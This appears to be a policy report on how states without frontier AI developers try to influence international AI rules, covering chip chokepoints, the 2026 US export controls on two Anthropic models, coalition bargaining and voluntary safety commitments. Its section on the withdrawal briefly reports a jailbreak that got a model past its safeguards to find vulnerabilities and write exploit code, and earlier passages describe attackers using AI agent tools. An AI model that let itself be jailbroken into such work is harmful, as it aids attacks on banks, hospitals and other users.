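# How NATO allies, middle powers and emerging economies shape international AI rules

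## The states, the forums and the question

International rules on artificial intelligence (AI) include treaties, joint declarations, technical standards, export controls, and national laws that apply to companies abroad. Governments write them to influence how companies and armed forces build and use AI. Two states, the United States and China, host nearly all the developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Every other state, whether a NATO ally such as Canada, a chip maker such as South Korea or a large emerging economy such as India, depends mostly on models that companies build under another state's jurisdiction. These states still try to shape the rules. This report examines how far they can succeed, by what means, and whether a direct agreement between the United States and China would achieve more. Much of the evidence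 comes from older technologies.

### Where the models, chips and computing capacity are

Training and running a frontier model takes very large numbers of specialised chips, and most of them end up in the United States. *Geopolitics of AI*, a set of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which works partly from customs records, puts the American share of AI computing capacity since 2022 at 72% and the Chinese share at about 10%, including chips made in China. All other countries share the remaining 18% or so. China's total is hard to estimate because many of its chips were smuggled in, roughly a third according to the group's median estimate in April 2026.

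A country can have many data centres but little control over what runs in them, because foreign companies may own the computing capacity. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Germany has 529 data centres and the United Kingdom 523, both more than China's 449, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual statistical survey of the field. Those counts ignore the size of each site, which is why they differ so much from the figures for computing capacity.

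The survey also counts "notable" models by country. In 2025, American institutions produced 50, Chinese institutions 30 and South Korean institutions 5, while Canada, France and the United Kingdom had one each. The count probably overstates how widely frontier work has spread, because "notable" includes historically significant and heavily cited models as well as the most capable. The commentator Dror Poleg, who charted Epoch AI's data up to August 2026, found that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train frontier models.

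Manufacturing is the exception, because a few states outside the two powers control supplies that both need. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes virtually every leading AI chip, and two of the three main makers of the memory that goes with those chips are South Korean.

### Risks that cross borders

Cyberattacks are the clearest case of a model built in one country doing harm in another. ARTEX is an open-source program for penetration testing, the authorised search for weak points in a network. It turns an operator's instructions into tasks for several AI agents, and it connects to models from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. In November 2026 the FBI warned that attackers had begun using ARTEX, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks on Banks, Hospitals* (2026). Some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged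 access in under three hours. In one campaign against South Korean financial institutions, attackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people. South Korea can regulate its banks, but it has no comparable power over the companies whose models such a tool uses.

Other cases involve a wider mix of nationalities. In 2025 groups linked to China used Anthropic's model Claude against foreign governments and critical infrastructure, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank. Russian hackers adapt and retrain open-source models instead of building their own, according to a report by Britain's cyber security agency covered in ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. Governments cannot recall a model once its developer has published it for download.

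Access to the best defensive tools also depends on foreign decisions. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the company first gave access to a consortium of firms and organisations that maintain critical software, and in June to 150 more organisations in fifteen countries. ASPI's *US export control on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) summarises how the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June to suspend foreign nationals' access to two newer models. Lawfare reported in October 2026 that the models had become available again on 1 July. Hospitals and banks in allied countries had no say in any of these decisions.

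### Middle powers, emerging economies and their overlaps

For AI purposes, a middle power is a state that hosts no frontier developer but has enough market, industry or diplomatic weight to affect how companies build AI or how people use it. An emerging economy is a fast-growing lower- or middle-income state, such as India, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia or Kenya, and some emerging economies are also middle powers.

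Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what a middle power is. *The Middle Power Moment* (Patrick, 2026) traces the idea to the sixteenth-century Italian writer Giovanni Botero, who described a class of states between the great and the small that were strong enough to stand without help. Australian and Canadian diplomats revived the idea after 1945. Some analysts now rank states by population and economic output, while others look for a record of solving shared problems and of independence from any patron. Russia meets the test of size but not of conduct, and a NATO ally that simply followed Washington on AI would fail the test of independence. Several obvious candidates also dislike the label. India expects to become a great power, Brazil prefers "major" or "emerging" power, and France and the United Kingdom hold permanent seats on the UN Security Council.

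Writers on AI have a narrower disagreement about which countries count as middle powers. Earlier ones reserved the term for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, argue that wealth is the wrong criterion, since Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in their sample and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several rich countries. They instead classify countries by whether any developer headquartered there has trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the frontier threshold in a Californian law. France and Canada are the boundary cases. Their leading developers, Mistral AI and Cohere, release general-purpose models that are estimated to fall below the threshold, so a single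 larger training run could change either country's classification.

The European Union fits awkwardly under any definition of a middle power because it is not a state and, with 450 million people, is too large to be called middle-sized. Emerson (2026), in *A 'Middle Power Coalition' and Why This Has Become a Global Necessity*, thinks "like-minded" suits Europeans better, though the term leaves open what they are like-minded about.

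The groups also overlap. All seven states below belong to the G20, the forum of large economies.

| State | NATO | G7 | OECD | BRICS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| China | No | No | No | Yes |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Türkiye | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| South Korea | No | No | Yes | No |
| India | No | No | No | Yes |
| Brazil | No | No | No | Yes |

The G7 is a club of rich democracies, the OECD is a wider body of mostly advanced economies, and BRICS is a group of large non-Western states that includes China and Russia. Türkiye is both a NATO ally and an emerging economy. It has a customs union with the EU and belongs to the coalition that gives Ukraine military support, but Patrick notes that its own plans for a regional order failed, partly because its neighbours did not trust its motives.

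More governments seek India's cooperation than that of any other state in the table. India belongs to BRICS with China and to the Quad, a security partnership, with the United States, Japan and Australia. Carney and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, visited New Delhi within days of each other in March 2026, and the EU has stepped up its AI cooperation with India and Brazil. NATO's largest member, the United States, is one of the two powers. The alliance decides by consensus, so the other allies can use it to influence American practice but not to adopt a rule that Washington opposes.

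### Carney's case for coalitions, and the doubt about it

Mark Carney, the prime minister of Canada, made the best-known case for joint action by these states at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026. In *Davos 2026*, Carney (2026) argued that great powers now use tariffs, finance and supply chains to coerce others, and that the old rules-based order is not coming back. He said that great powers have the markets and armies to act alone, but a middle power that bargains alone with a hegemon does so "from weakness" and competes with its peers to be the most accommodating. If each country built its own fortress, he argued, everyone would be poorer, whereas shared investment in resilience costs less. He proposed "variable geometry", a different coalition for each issue, made up of states with enough common ground on it. His examples included support for Ukraine and buyers' clubs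 for critical minerals. He mentioned AI in one sentence, saying that Canada was working with like-minded democracies to avoid being forced to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers" (giant cloud companies).

Critics have mostly accepted Carney's diagnosis but doubted his remedy. Internationale Politik's *The Carney Doctrine Needs a Dose of Realism* (2026) points out that the doctrine, taken to its conclusion, requires states to promise to help one another against coercion. Under such a promise, Europe and Canada would have had to give Japan clear and measurable support when Beijing retaliated over the Japanese prime minister's remarks on Taiwan. No mechanism for that exists, and the states concerned are too varied and too wary of upsetting a great power to create one soon. Washington and Beijing can also play them off against each other. Carney had agreed a "strategic partnership" with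 Xi Jinping in Beijing shortly before the speech.

Middle powers' second weakness is that they lack coercive power. During the UN meetings of September 2026, the analyst James Lewis told GZERO Media that middle powers have to persuade the United States or China to change their minds, and have little leverage to do so. That week, France convened the Security Council to discuss the risks of AI, and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face gave warnings, but neither the United States nor China was willing to slow down. President Trump used the UN podium to reject any "globalist scheme to control" the technology. China is more supportive of international rules, at least in its statements. Its embassy in Washington, while denying a suspected Chinese role in intrusions into US government systems, called for new international rules on cybersecurity, according to Hindustan Times' *FBI warns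 AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets, after series*.

France and Germany made an earlier attempt in 2019, when they launched an Alliance for Multilateralism. Some forty countries attended the launch. In Patrick's account, the project failed because some US allies feared offending Washington, less democratic states felt unwelcome, and it looked too European to everyone else.

Emma Ashford of the Stimson Center, a security think tank, told GZERO Media that middle powers do best on narrow issues where they avoid confronting the great powers directly. Her example was the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, whose members nearly abolished tariffs among themselves, which they could do on their own. Some AI policies also depend only on the states that adopt them. States can test models together, share incident reports, or agree on what their own armies will buy. But they cannot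 limit what a company in California or Hangzhou may train without the cooperation of the United States or China. The doubt about Carney's idea therefore applies much more strongly to some AI rules than to others.

### Kinds of forum and kinds of instrument

A bilateral forum has two states, and the most important one for AI is the direct channel between the United States and China. A minilateral group is a small set of chosen states that act without waiting for universal agreement. The Five Eyes intelligence partners (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) did this on 22 June 2026, when they jointly warned that advanced models would probably raise cyber risk within months (Mishcon de Reya, *Five Eyes on AIs*, 2026). An alliance, such as NATO, rests on a standing promise of mutual defence and usually has its own staff and planning. NATO's members have agreed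 principles for military AI. A universal forum, such as the UN General Assembly, is open to every state. In 2024 the Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, which includes passages on AI.

These forms differ in more than size. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, uses the classic definition of multilateralism, under which three or more states coordinate according to general principles of conduct. Natorski also discusses a stricter sense, in which a multilateral forum is inclusive and meets routinely. A hand-picked group need not do either. Such groups move faster, but they can multiply into rival clubs. They can also grow. The Financial Action Task Force began as a G7 project against money laundering and now has forty members.

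Any of these forums can produce either a binding instrument, which creates legal duties, or a voluntary one. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is a treaty that binds the states ratifying it. The declaration of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, which warned of possible catastrophic harm, is voluntary. Domestic AI governance also relies mostly on voluntary texts and guidance. Across the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, only 22% of the relevant provisions are in binding law.

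### Six tests

A rule's legal form is still a poor guide to its effect, since a treaty can require almost nothing and a voluntary standard can determine which products sell. Six questions make it possible to compare instruments as different as a UN resolution and an export-control list.

1. Whom does it cover? The answer may be governments, companies or armed forces, and it may or may not include the two powers. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its AI convention; five were Latin American and none was African.
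2. What must they do? A company either tests a model for named dangers before release or does not. It is much harder to break a promise to be "responsible".
3. How does anyone check? The methods, known together as verification, run from self-reporting to inspection by outsiders.
4. What happens to violators? The Financial Action Task Force publicly separates cooperating from non-cooperating jurisdictions. Almost none of the AI evaluation bodies that Schwab and colleagues examined has the power to act on what it finds.
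5. How fast does it act? Attackers were using ARTEX by August 2026. GitHub, the code-sharing site, no longer carried the original after 8 October, and the FBI advisory followed on 13 November, by which time copies and a commercial edition were in circulation.
6. Does it survive a change of government? The United States left the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade pact, in Trump's first term. The other members stayed, renamed it and have since admitted the United Kingdom. Treaties can also lose members when the threat changes: Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have announced their withdrawal from the ban on anti-personnel mines because they fear a Russian invasion.

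## What other states can withhold or offer

States without a frontier developer still sell things that the two powers need, and they can refuse to sell them. Analysts call a stage of the AI supply chain a chokepoint when so few suppliers control it that they could slow everyone else by withholding what they make. A supplier's bargaining power depends on how quickly buyers could find a substitute and on what the supplier needs from them. Most of the suppliers below rely on American AI models, and in June 2026 the US government showed how fast it could cut off access to them.

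### Dutch lithography machines

The Dutch company ASML controls the strongest chokepoint. It is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. Lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The newest EUV version costs $350 million and makes its light by firing a laser at 50,000 droplets of tin per second, according to Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?*.

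ASML's history gives some idea of how long a rival would need to catch up. The company has spent billions of dollars on its processes over three decades, according to the Washington Examiner's *Semiconductor supplier ASML continues to dominate, but for how long?*. It bought a competitor in EUV research in 2001 but had shipped only two prototypes by 2006, as MIT Technology Review's *How ASML took over the chipmaking chessboard* (2024) recounts. The US government also helped create ASML's monopoly. It refused the Japanese firms Canon and Nikon a licence to join the consortium researching EUV, and both dropped out.

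China still cannot make or buy an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine, but it has made more progress with the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. It plans to make five advanced DUV machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, whereas ASML shipped 131 in 2025, according to Euronext's *China's chip tool push*. Capacity's *China's DUV machines threaten ASML's chip monopoly* puts China's planned 2027 output at about 12% of ASML's expected capacity that year.

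ASML depends on a few suppliers. The German firms Zeiss and Trumpf make its mirrors and lasers, and Cymer, in San Diego, makes the light source. ASML cannot replace Cymer, even though only about 13% of its spending on suppliers goes to the United States, by the estimate in *The Fab visualizations*, an online companion to a book on chipmaking. In December 2025 the Commerce Department signed a letter of intent to provide $150 million to xLight, a Californian company developing an alternative EUV light source, Silicon Canals reported.

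A Dutch refusal to sell chipmaking machines would also take effect slowly. Chipmakers would keep the machines they already own, so the refusal would affect new factories first, and any shortage of AI chips would come later.

### Japanese materials and Korean memory

Japan's leverage comes from many products. Its firms make chip equipment and many of the chemicals that chip factories consume, including most of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on which lithography machines print. Chemicals can be replaced sooner than EUV machines. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) describes how Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, and how South Korea then built up its own producers. The restriction put temporary pressure on South Korea but weakened Japan's hold over a customer. Japanese suppliers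 also depend on sales to foreign chipmakers, and Japan relies on the United States for its defence.

Some materials give other states leverage over China as well. China is the largest producer of raw silicon, but according to Liu's figures, Germany and South Korea purified about 69% of the silicon it used.

South Korea's main asset is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data quickly. Samsung and SK Hynix make it in Korea, and their one large rival, Micron, is American. A Korean embargo would therefore leave the United States with one domestic source and China with much less. Micron could not soon make up the shortfall, because new memory factories take years to build. But Samsung and SK Hynix need Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals, and American chip designers are among their most important customers.

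### Electricity, industrial data and customers

Canada, Norway and the Gulf states can offer electricity and land for data centres. No country has a monopoly on these, so a host competes mainly on speed. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that the benchmark for building a large data centre is 18 to 24 months. He thinks a country that could get a gigawatt running in one to two years would have something worth trading, because developers are short of capacity for running their models and face local opposition at home. The host would still need American chips. Leicht said that when the United Arab Emirates negotiated its data-centre deals, it had difficulty getting Washington to allow the chips in at all and could ask for little else.

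Industrial data is harder to value. German manufacturers, for example, hold records of machines and production lines that developers cannot collect from the internet. Leicht thinks American laboratories want partnerships with established industries partly for such data. Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral AI, calls it a "fundamental error" for Europe to rely on its data and expertise while others build the models. He argues, according to ITPro's *Europe must invest in its own AI companies*, that the model determines what an application can do, and that its owner can raise the price or end access without notice. Mensch sells a rival product, but his point about control is sound. Data also loses much of its bargaining value after the first sale because the buyer can keep a copy.

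The European Union, India and Brazil all have large markets, the only asset on this list that they share. American developers want revenue from those markets, and governments can attach legal conditions to access. But a government that shuts out a model also denies it to its own companies. How much that would hurt them depends on the alternatives. Chinese models can reportedly do most of what Anthropic's Fable 5 can do, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, but relying on them would replace one foreign dependence with another. A European substitute would be expensive. The European Commission's upper estimate for its sovereign AI plans is €18 billion, while research for CCIA Europe, a trade body of mostly American firms with an interest in a high figure, put the cost at €115 billion over ten years.

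### The withdrawal of June 2026

Anthropic released the two models it later had to withdraw, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a prompting method that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

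The order of 12 June was a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, placing both models under export controls. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported that the controls covered every location outside the United States and every foreign person inside it. Anthropic would need a licence to export, re-export or domestically transfer the models, and faced penalties if it did not comply. An official told Axios that the government had first tried and failed to persuade the company to pause the release.

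The order took effect at once. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

The security benefit of the withdrawal looks small. When Anthropic tested other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that American export controls don't reach. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but more than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts also asked Washington to lift the restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund.

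The legal basis for the order was also unsettled. Export-control law covers goods, software and technical information that cross a border, but a foreign customer of Anthropic sends questions to a model that stays on the company's servers. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, argues that the government had not settled what counts as an export in this situation. *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (The Indian Express, 2026) describes the order as the first major use of these laws directly against AI models.

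The legal doubt made little practical difference to allies, because Anthropic obeyed within hours. Lifting the controls did not restore the earlier position either. Lutnick's letter lifting them recorded Anthropic's agreement to work with the government on releasing future models, and the Commerce Department can withdraw access again when it sees fit, as Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) points out.

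### Who could use the restricted models

The selection of foreign users began before the June order. Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic shared the earlier Claude Mythos Preview in April, started with about 50 organisations, and the company then proposed adding some 70 more. The White House objected on security grounds, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). Officials also reportedly feared that Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to serve the added organisations. A spokesperson replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that the company was discussing additional partners with the government, as Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported.

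After several more weeks of those talks, Anthropic went ahead on 2 June with the expansion to 150 more organisations. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each partner had to meet the company's security requirements and maintain code on which a successful attack could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The newcomers included Samsung, SK Hynix, the Korean telecoms company SK Telecom, NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, according to a Financial Times report that Digital Today summarised. India was among the countries on the list. No public evidence shows that Anthropic chose the two Korean memory makers, Samsung and SK Hynix, for their place in the chip supply chain.

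The government also considered ties to China. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, US officials worried that Mythos had reached partners too close to Beijing. This reportedly referred to a South Korean telecoms provider, even though South Korea is a US treaty ally and makes components that American developers need.

European institutions also had an uneven experience. Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, but the export order removed it within days (Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026)). At the G7 summit in Évian that month, leaders and diplomats discussed with Lutnick a scheme to let "trusted partners", either countries or companies, use the most advanced models (Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge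 US AI models* (2026)). Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, offered cooperation there and did not threaten to withhold anything. She argued that sharing was in the two sides' "mutual interest" because they already used each other's technology and had interconnected financial systems (The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026)).

ENISA had received Mythos 5 by 10 September, The New Indian Express reported in *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). OpenAI had already given the agency its latest models. In June, while Anthropic's models were unavailable, OpenAI was arranging access for ENISA and NATO, according to the Financial Times report quoted in Newsquawk's *The US and Europe have discussed creating a “trusted partner” scheme*. Competition between American developers therefore gives allies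 a second possible source of access. This helps less when the US government intervenes with both developers. In late June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request.

Britain was one of the few countries that could evaluate Mythos at the start, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*. But The National reported that in the summer of 2026 Anthropic, for the first time, did not give its latest model to Britain's AI security institute, the government body that tests advanced models.

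### Trading data centres and components for access

Leicht proposes turning such favours into contracts. A country would help a developer build a large data centre quickly, and the developer would promise in writing that customers there will get the same models as customers in the United States, at the same time. Leicht calls this access parity. He said existing deals lack this guarantee because governments negotiated them before the need was obvious.

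Leicht would rather see countries sign with companies than with the US government, because Washington can reopen a bargain over an unrelated dispute. This happened with the United Kingdom's Technology Prosperity Deal in December 2025, when American negotiators brought food safety standards into the talks. But companies can be unreliable partners too. OpenAI later backed out of its part of the UK data-centre plans, citing copyright rules and energy prices, and it also withdrew from part of a project in Norway, which Microsoft took over. Leicht answers that a developer with billions of dollars in foreign data centres would have its own reasons to lobby Washington for an exemption.

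The interviewer, Tom Reed, doubted that lobbying would achieve much once the government had decided to cut access on security grounds. Leicht largely agreed. Parity, as he uses the term, protects against commercial discrimination, where Americans can buy a model and foreigners cannot. The June order did not breach it at first, because nobody could use Fable 5. But for restricted models such as Mythos, Leicht thinks allies would have to accept common security standards, probably American ones, including limits on business with China. On 26 June, a week after the interview, American organisations regained Mythos 5 while foreign partners had to wait, which supports his view.

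States could also offer components in exchange for access to AI models. Leicht wants middle powers to occupy bottlenecks that will still matter when AI is cheap, such as advanced manufacturing, so that the United States has a lasting reason to keep them supplied. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a Chatham House research paper, also recommends specialising in one part of the supply chain, as one of four strategies. But the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain group, in late June, while the controls on Mythos and Fable were still in force. They agreed to cooperate on supplies without first securing access to the models.

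### A joint threat by the holders of chokepoints

In *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj proposes a tougher approach, in which the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan, Canada, Norway, Germany and Britain would pool their machines, memory, equipment, energy, data and expertise, and negotiate for frontier models as a bloc. The implied threat is that they would respond jointly to an American cut-off. The proposal draws on the negotiations over export controls on chipmaking equipment, where ASML's monopoly gave the Dutch almost no leverage and attracted more American pressure, because Washington could retaliate over defence, finance and trade. A coalition would have more ways to respond to such retaliation.

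Washington could respond to a supply embargo with the reprisals that Leicht lists when discussing a different plan, for allies to build their own frontier model. These include tariffs on unrelated goods and an end to intelligence cooperation, which matters especially to Europeans because of Ukraine. The United States could also withhold chips and coding agents, the AI systems that now do much of the programming at leading laboratories.

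Timing favours Washington as well. Anthropic switched off its models within hours of the letter, whereas a halt in sales of lithography machines might take many months to reduce the supply of AI chips. A coalition would therefore suffer first and have to hold together until its own measures took effect. Washington could offer individual members separate deals long before then.

### A toy example of a split coalition

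The numbers here are invented and illustrate only the structure of the problem. Each coalition member chooses either to hold (keep to the joint threat) or to deal (accept a separate American offer). Higher numbers are better for that member.

| The member's choice | All the others hold | The others have dealt |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 10 | 4 |
| Deal | 12 | 6 |
| Deal and pay a penalty of 3 | 9 | 3 |

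Suppose first that there is no penalty. If the others hold, a member gets 12 by dealing and 10 by holding. If the others deal, it gets 6 by dealing and 4 by holding. Each member therefore gains 2 by dealing, whatever it expects the others to do. So they all deal and get 6 each, although each would have had 10 if everyone had held. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not solve it, because a member that is certain its partners will hold still does better by dealing.

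A penalty of 3 for dealing makes holding the better choice. If the others hold, dealing now yields 9 and holding yields 10. If they do not, dealing yields 3 and holding yields 4. Any penalty above 2 would have the same effect, and if it worked it would never be imposed, because no one would deal.

The United States can respond by improving its offer. If the first member to leave gets 14 instead of 12, it keeps 11 after the penalty, more than the 10 from holding, and leaves anyway. The United States can also retaliate. A tariff that costs each loyal member 2 lowers the reward for holding from 10 to 8, less than the 9 it would keep by accepting the original offer. The coalition has to set a penalty high enough to counter the best offer and the worst threat Washington could make, without knowing either in advance.

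If members face the same choice every year, losing future cooperation can be a penalty for defecting, even without a treaty. Suppose one defection ends cooperation for good. A member that makes a separate deal gains 2 this year but loses 4 in every later year, because it gets 6 instead of 10. It will keep cooperating if it values next year's payoff at least a third as much as this year's. But a long-term guarantee of access from Washington would remove that future loss. Leicht's contracts are guarantees of this kind, although he wants developers to sign them. One country's successful bargain for access could therefore weaken the joint threat that the others rely on.

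### Whether real coalitions could impose the penalty

The EU comes closest to being able to enforce a common position among states, because its court can fine members that break EU law. In principle, it could bind the Netherlands and Germany. But the court's reach would not extend to Japan, South Korea, Canada, Norway and Britain, which supply the memory chips, much of the chipmaking equipment and much of the energy.

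Outside the EU, members would have to punish one another by withholding supplies, which would be expensive. If the Dutch stopped machine sales to Samsung and SK Hynix because South Korea had made its own deal, ASML would lose two large customers and the coalition would permanently lose its control over memory chips. South Korea could reasonably doubt that the Dutch would do it. Japan's 2019 export restrictions on South Korea show that states do sometimes use chokepoints against a neighbour, but they set two of the proposed members against each other and left South Korea less dependent on Japan.

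In 2026 a dozen states, including Britain, Canada and France, backed a ban on trade with Israeli settlements in the West Bank, and The National presents this as a model for what middle powers could do together. But the ban targets a small outside economy that can do little to divide the group, while a coalition against an American cut-off would face the country that protects most of its members.

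Compensation may be more realistic than punishment. If members paid 3 from a common fund to any state that held, that state would get 13 for holding against 12 for not holding, or 7 against 6, and nobody would have to fine an ally. Unlike a penalty, the fund would cost money every time the coalition succeeded, and contributors would need to agree in advance on who deserved help and how much. It would also have to cover losses in defence and intelligence, which money can make up for only slowly.

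Guywj concedes that Washington might pick off the members one by one, but defends the attempt as a way to test, with little to lose, whether allies can stay together at all. European governments have so far focused on reducing their exposure. On 3 December 2026 the French president and the Dutch prime minister announced projects by eight companies, including ASML, Mistral AI, Siemens and BMW, to build computing capacity, design chips and develop industrial models in Europe. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026) quotes von der Leyen explaining that both the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year. The plan commits the companies to invest together but does not commit any member state to withholding anything.

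## Joint declarations and voluntary commitments

Governments that will not withhold supplies can still state in writing how they expect developers to behave. A joint declaration takes weeks to agree and rarely needs a parliamentary vote, while a treaty often takes years. A declaration creates no legal duty, so its effect depends on how companies, regulators and critics use it.

### From declaration to norm

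A norm is a shared expectation of how states or companies should behave, whether or not any law enforces it. A declaration can become a norm in roughly five steps. First, a few governments draft a text, usually in general terms so that others can accept it. Second, other governments sign it. Third, companies pledge to carry out specific tasks based on the text, such as publishing a safety plan by a certain date. Fourth, someone outside the companies checks whether they kept their pledges. Fifth, legislators and large customers copy the wording into laws and contracts, so a company that ignores it risks a fine or a lost sale.

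Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, argue that a norm rarely starts to spread quickly before about a third of all states accept it, or about 64 countries today. They add that some states are "critical" because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. A landmine ban, for instance, needed support from countries that made landmines. For norms on frontier AI models, the critical states are the United States and China.

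In AI, the process has usually failed at the fourth step, checking compliance. The governments behind the main texts gave nobody that job, so academics and campaign groups have done it, using only what companies choose to publish.

### The summits at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Pouget (2024), in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, credits the summit with helping, with strong American support, to set the tone of the global debate. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the summit's declaration, as did the European Union. The signatories agreed that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm and that they should study the danger together, but accepted few specific duties.

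Companies promised more at the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI, as well as the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit. In it, the company had to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain how it would stay below that level. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below that level.

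The third summit, held in Paris in February 2025, focused more on investment. President Emmanuel Macron renamed it the AI Action Summit and used it to announce €109 billion for AI in France. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reports that 58 countries signed the final statement, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. China signed, but the United States and Britain refused, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The Standard quoted a British spokesperson who complained that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and avoided hard questions about national security.

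The British complaint was fair. DW (2025) reported that the signatories wanted AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", but nobody could test a company against that list. Olson, in *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe*, pointed out that the 799-word statement focused on economic opportunity and did little to advance the testing measures from Bletchley and Seoul. The physicist Max Tegmark told her that the summit should have turned those voluntary commitments into requirements. India held the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

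### What companies did with the Seoul and Hiroshima texts

Twelve of the 20 Seoul companies had published safety frameworks by late 2025. About half of these frameworks appeared in February 2025, around the deadline, so a fixed date seems to have helped. The summit did not prompt all of them, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before it.

The content of the frameworks was much weaker than the companies' record of publishing them. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve documents against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have reached only 52%. The researchers work with SaferAI, a group that wants stricter risk management, and their standard was demanding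 for a young industry.

Companies also write their own thresholds and can change them. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework so that it could adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. xAI met the Seoul deadline with a draft framework and promised a final version within three months, but took about six months to produce it.

The best-known dispute over an alleged breach involved Google, which released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and took more than a month to publish a detailed account of its safety testing. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of violating its Seoul commitments. Google said it was keeping them. The commitments set up no body to decide who was right, and Google suffered no penalty beyond the publicity.

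The promises companies made earlier to the White House, in 2023 and 2024, give a broader measure of behaviour. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was just over 50% overall, but only 17% for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Secrecy may partly explain the low score, since companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in public. But outsiders cannot tell a well-protected company from a careless one if neither discloses anything.

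The Seoul promise to publish safety frameworks became law in California. In September 2025, sixteen months after the summit, the state enacted a law requiring large frontier developers to publish one. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models relies on similar frameworks. American companies had already accepted the idea in public, so it was harder for them to call it unworkable when legislators took it up.

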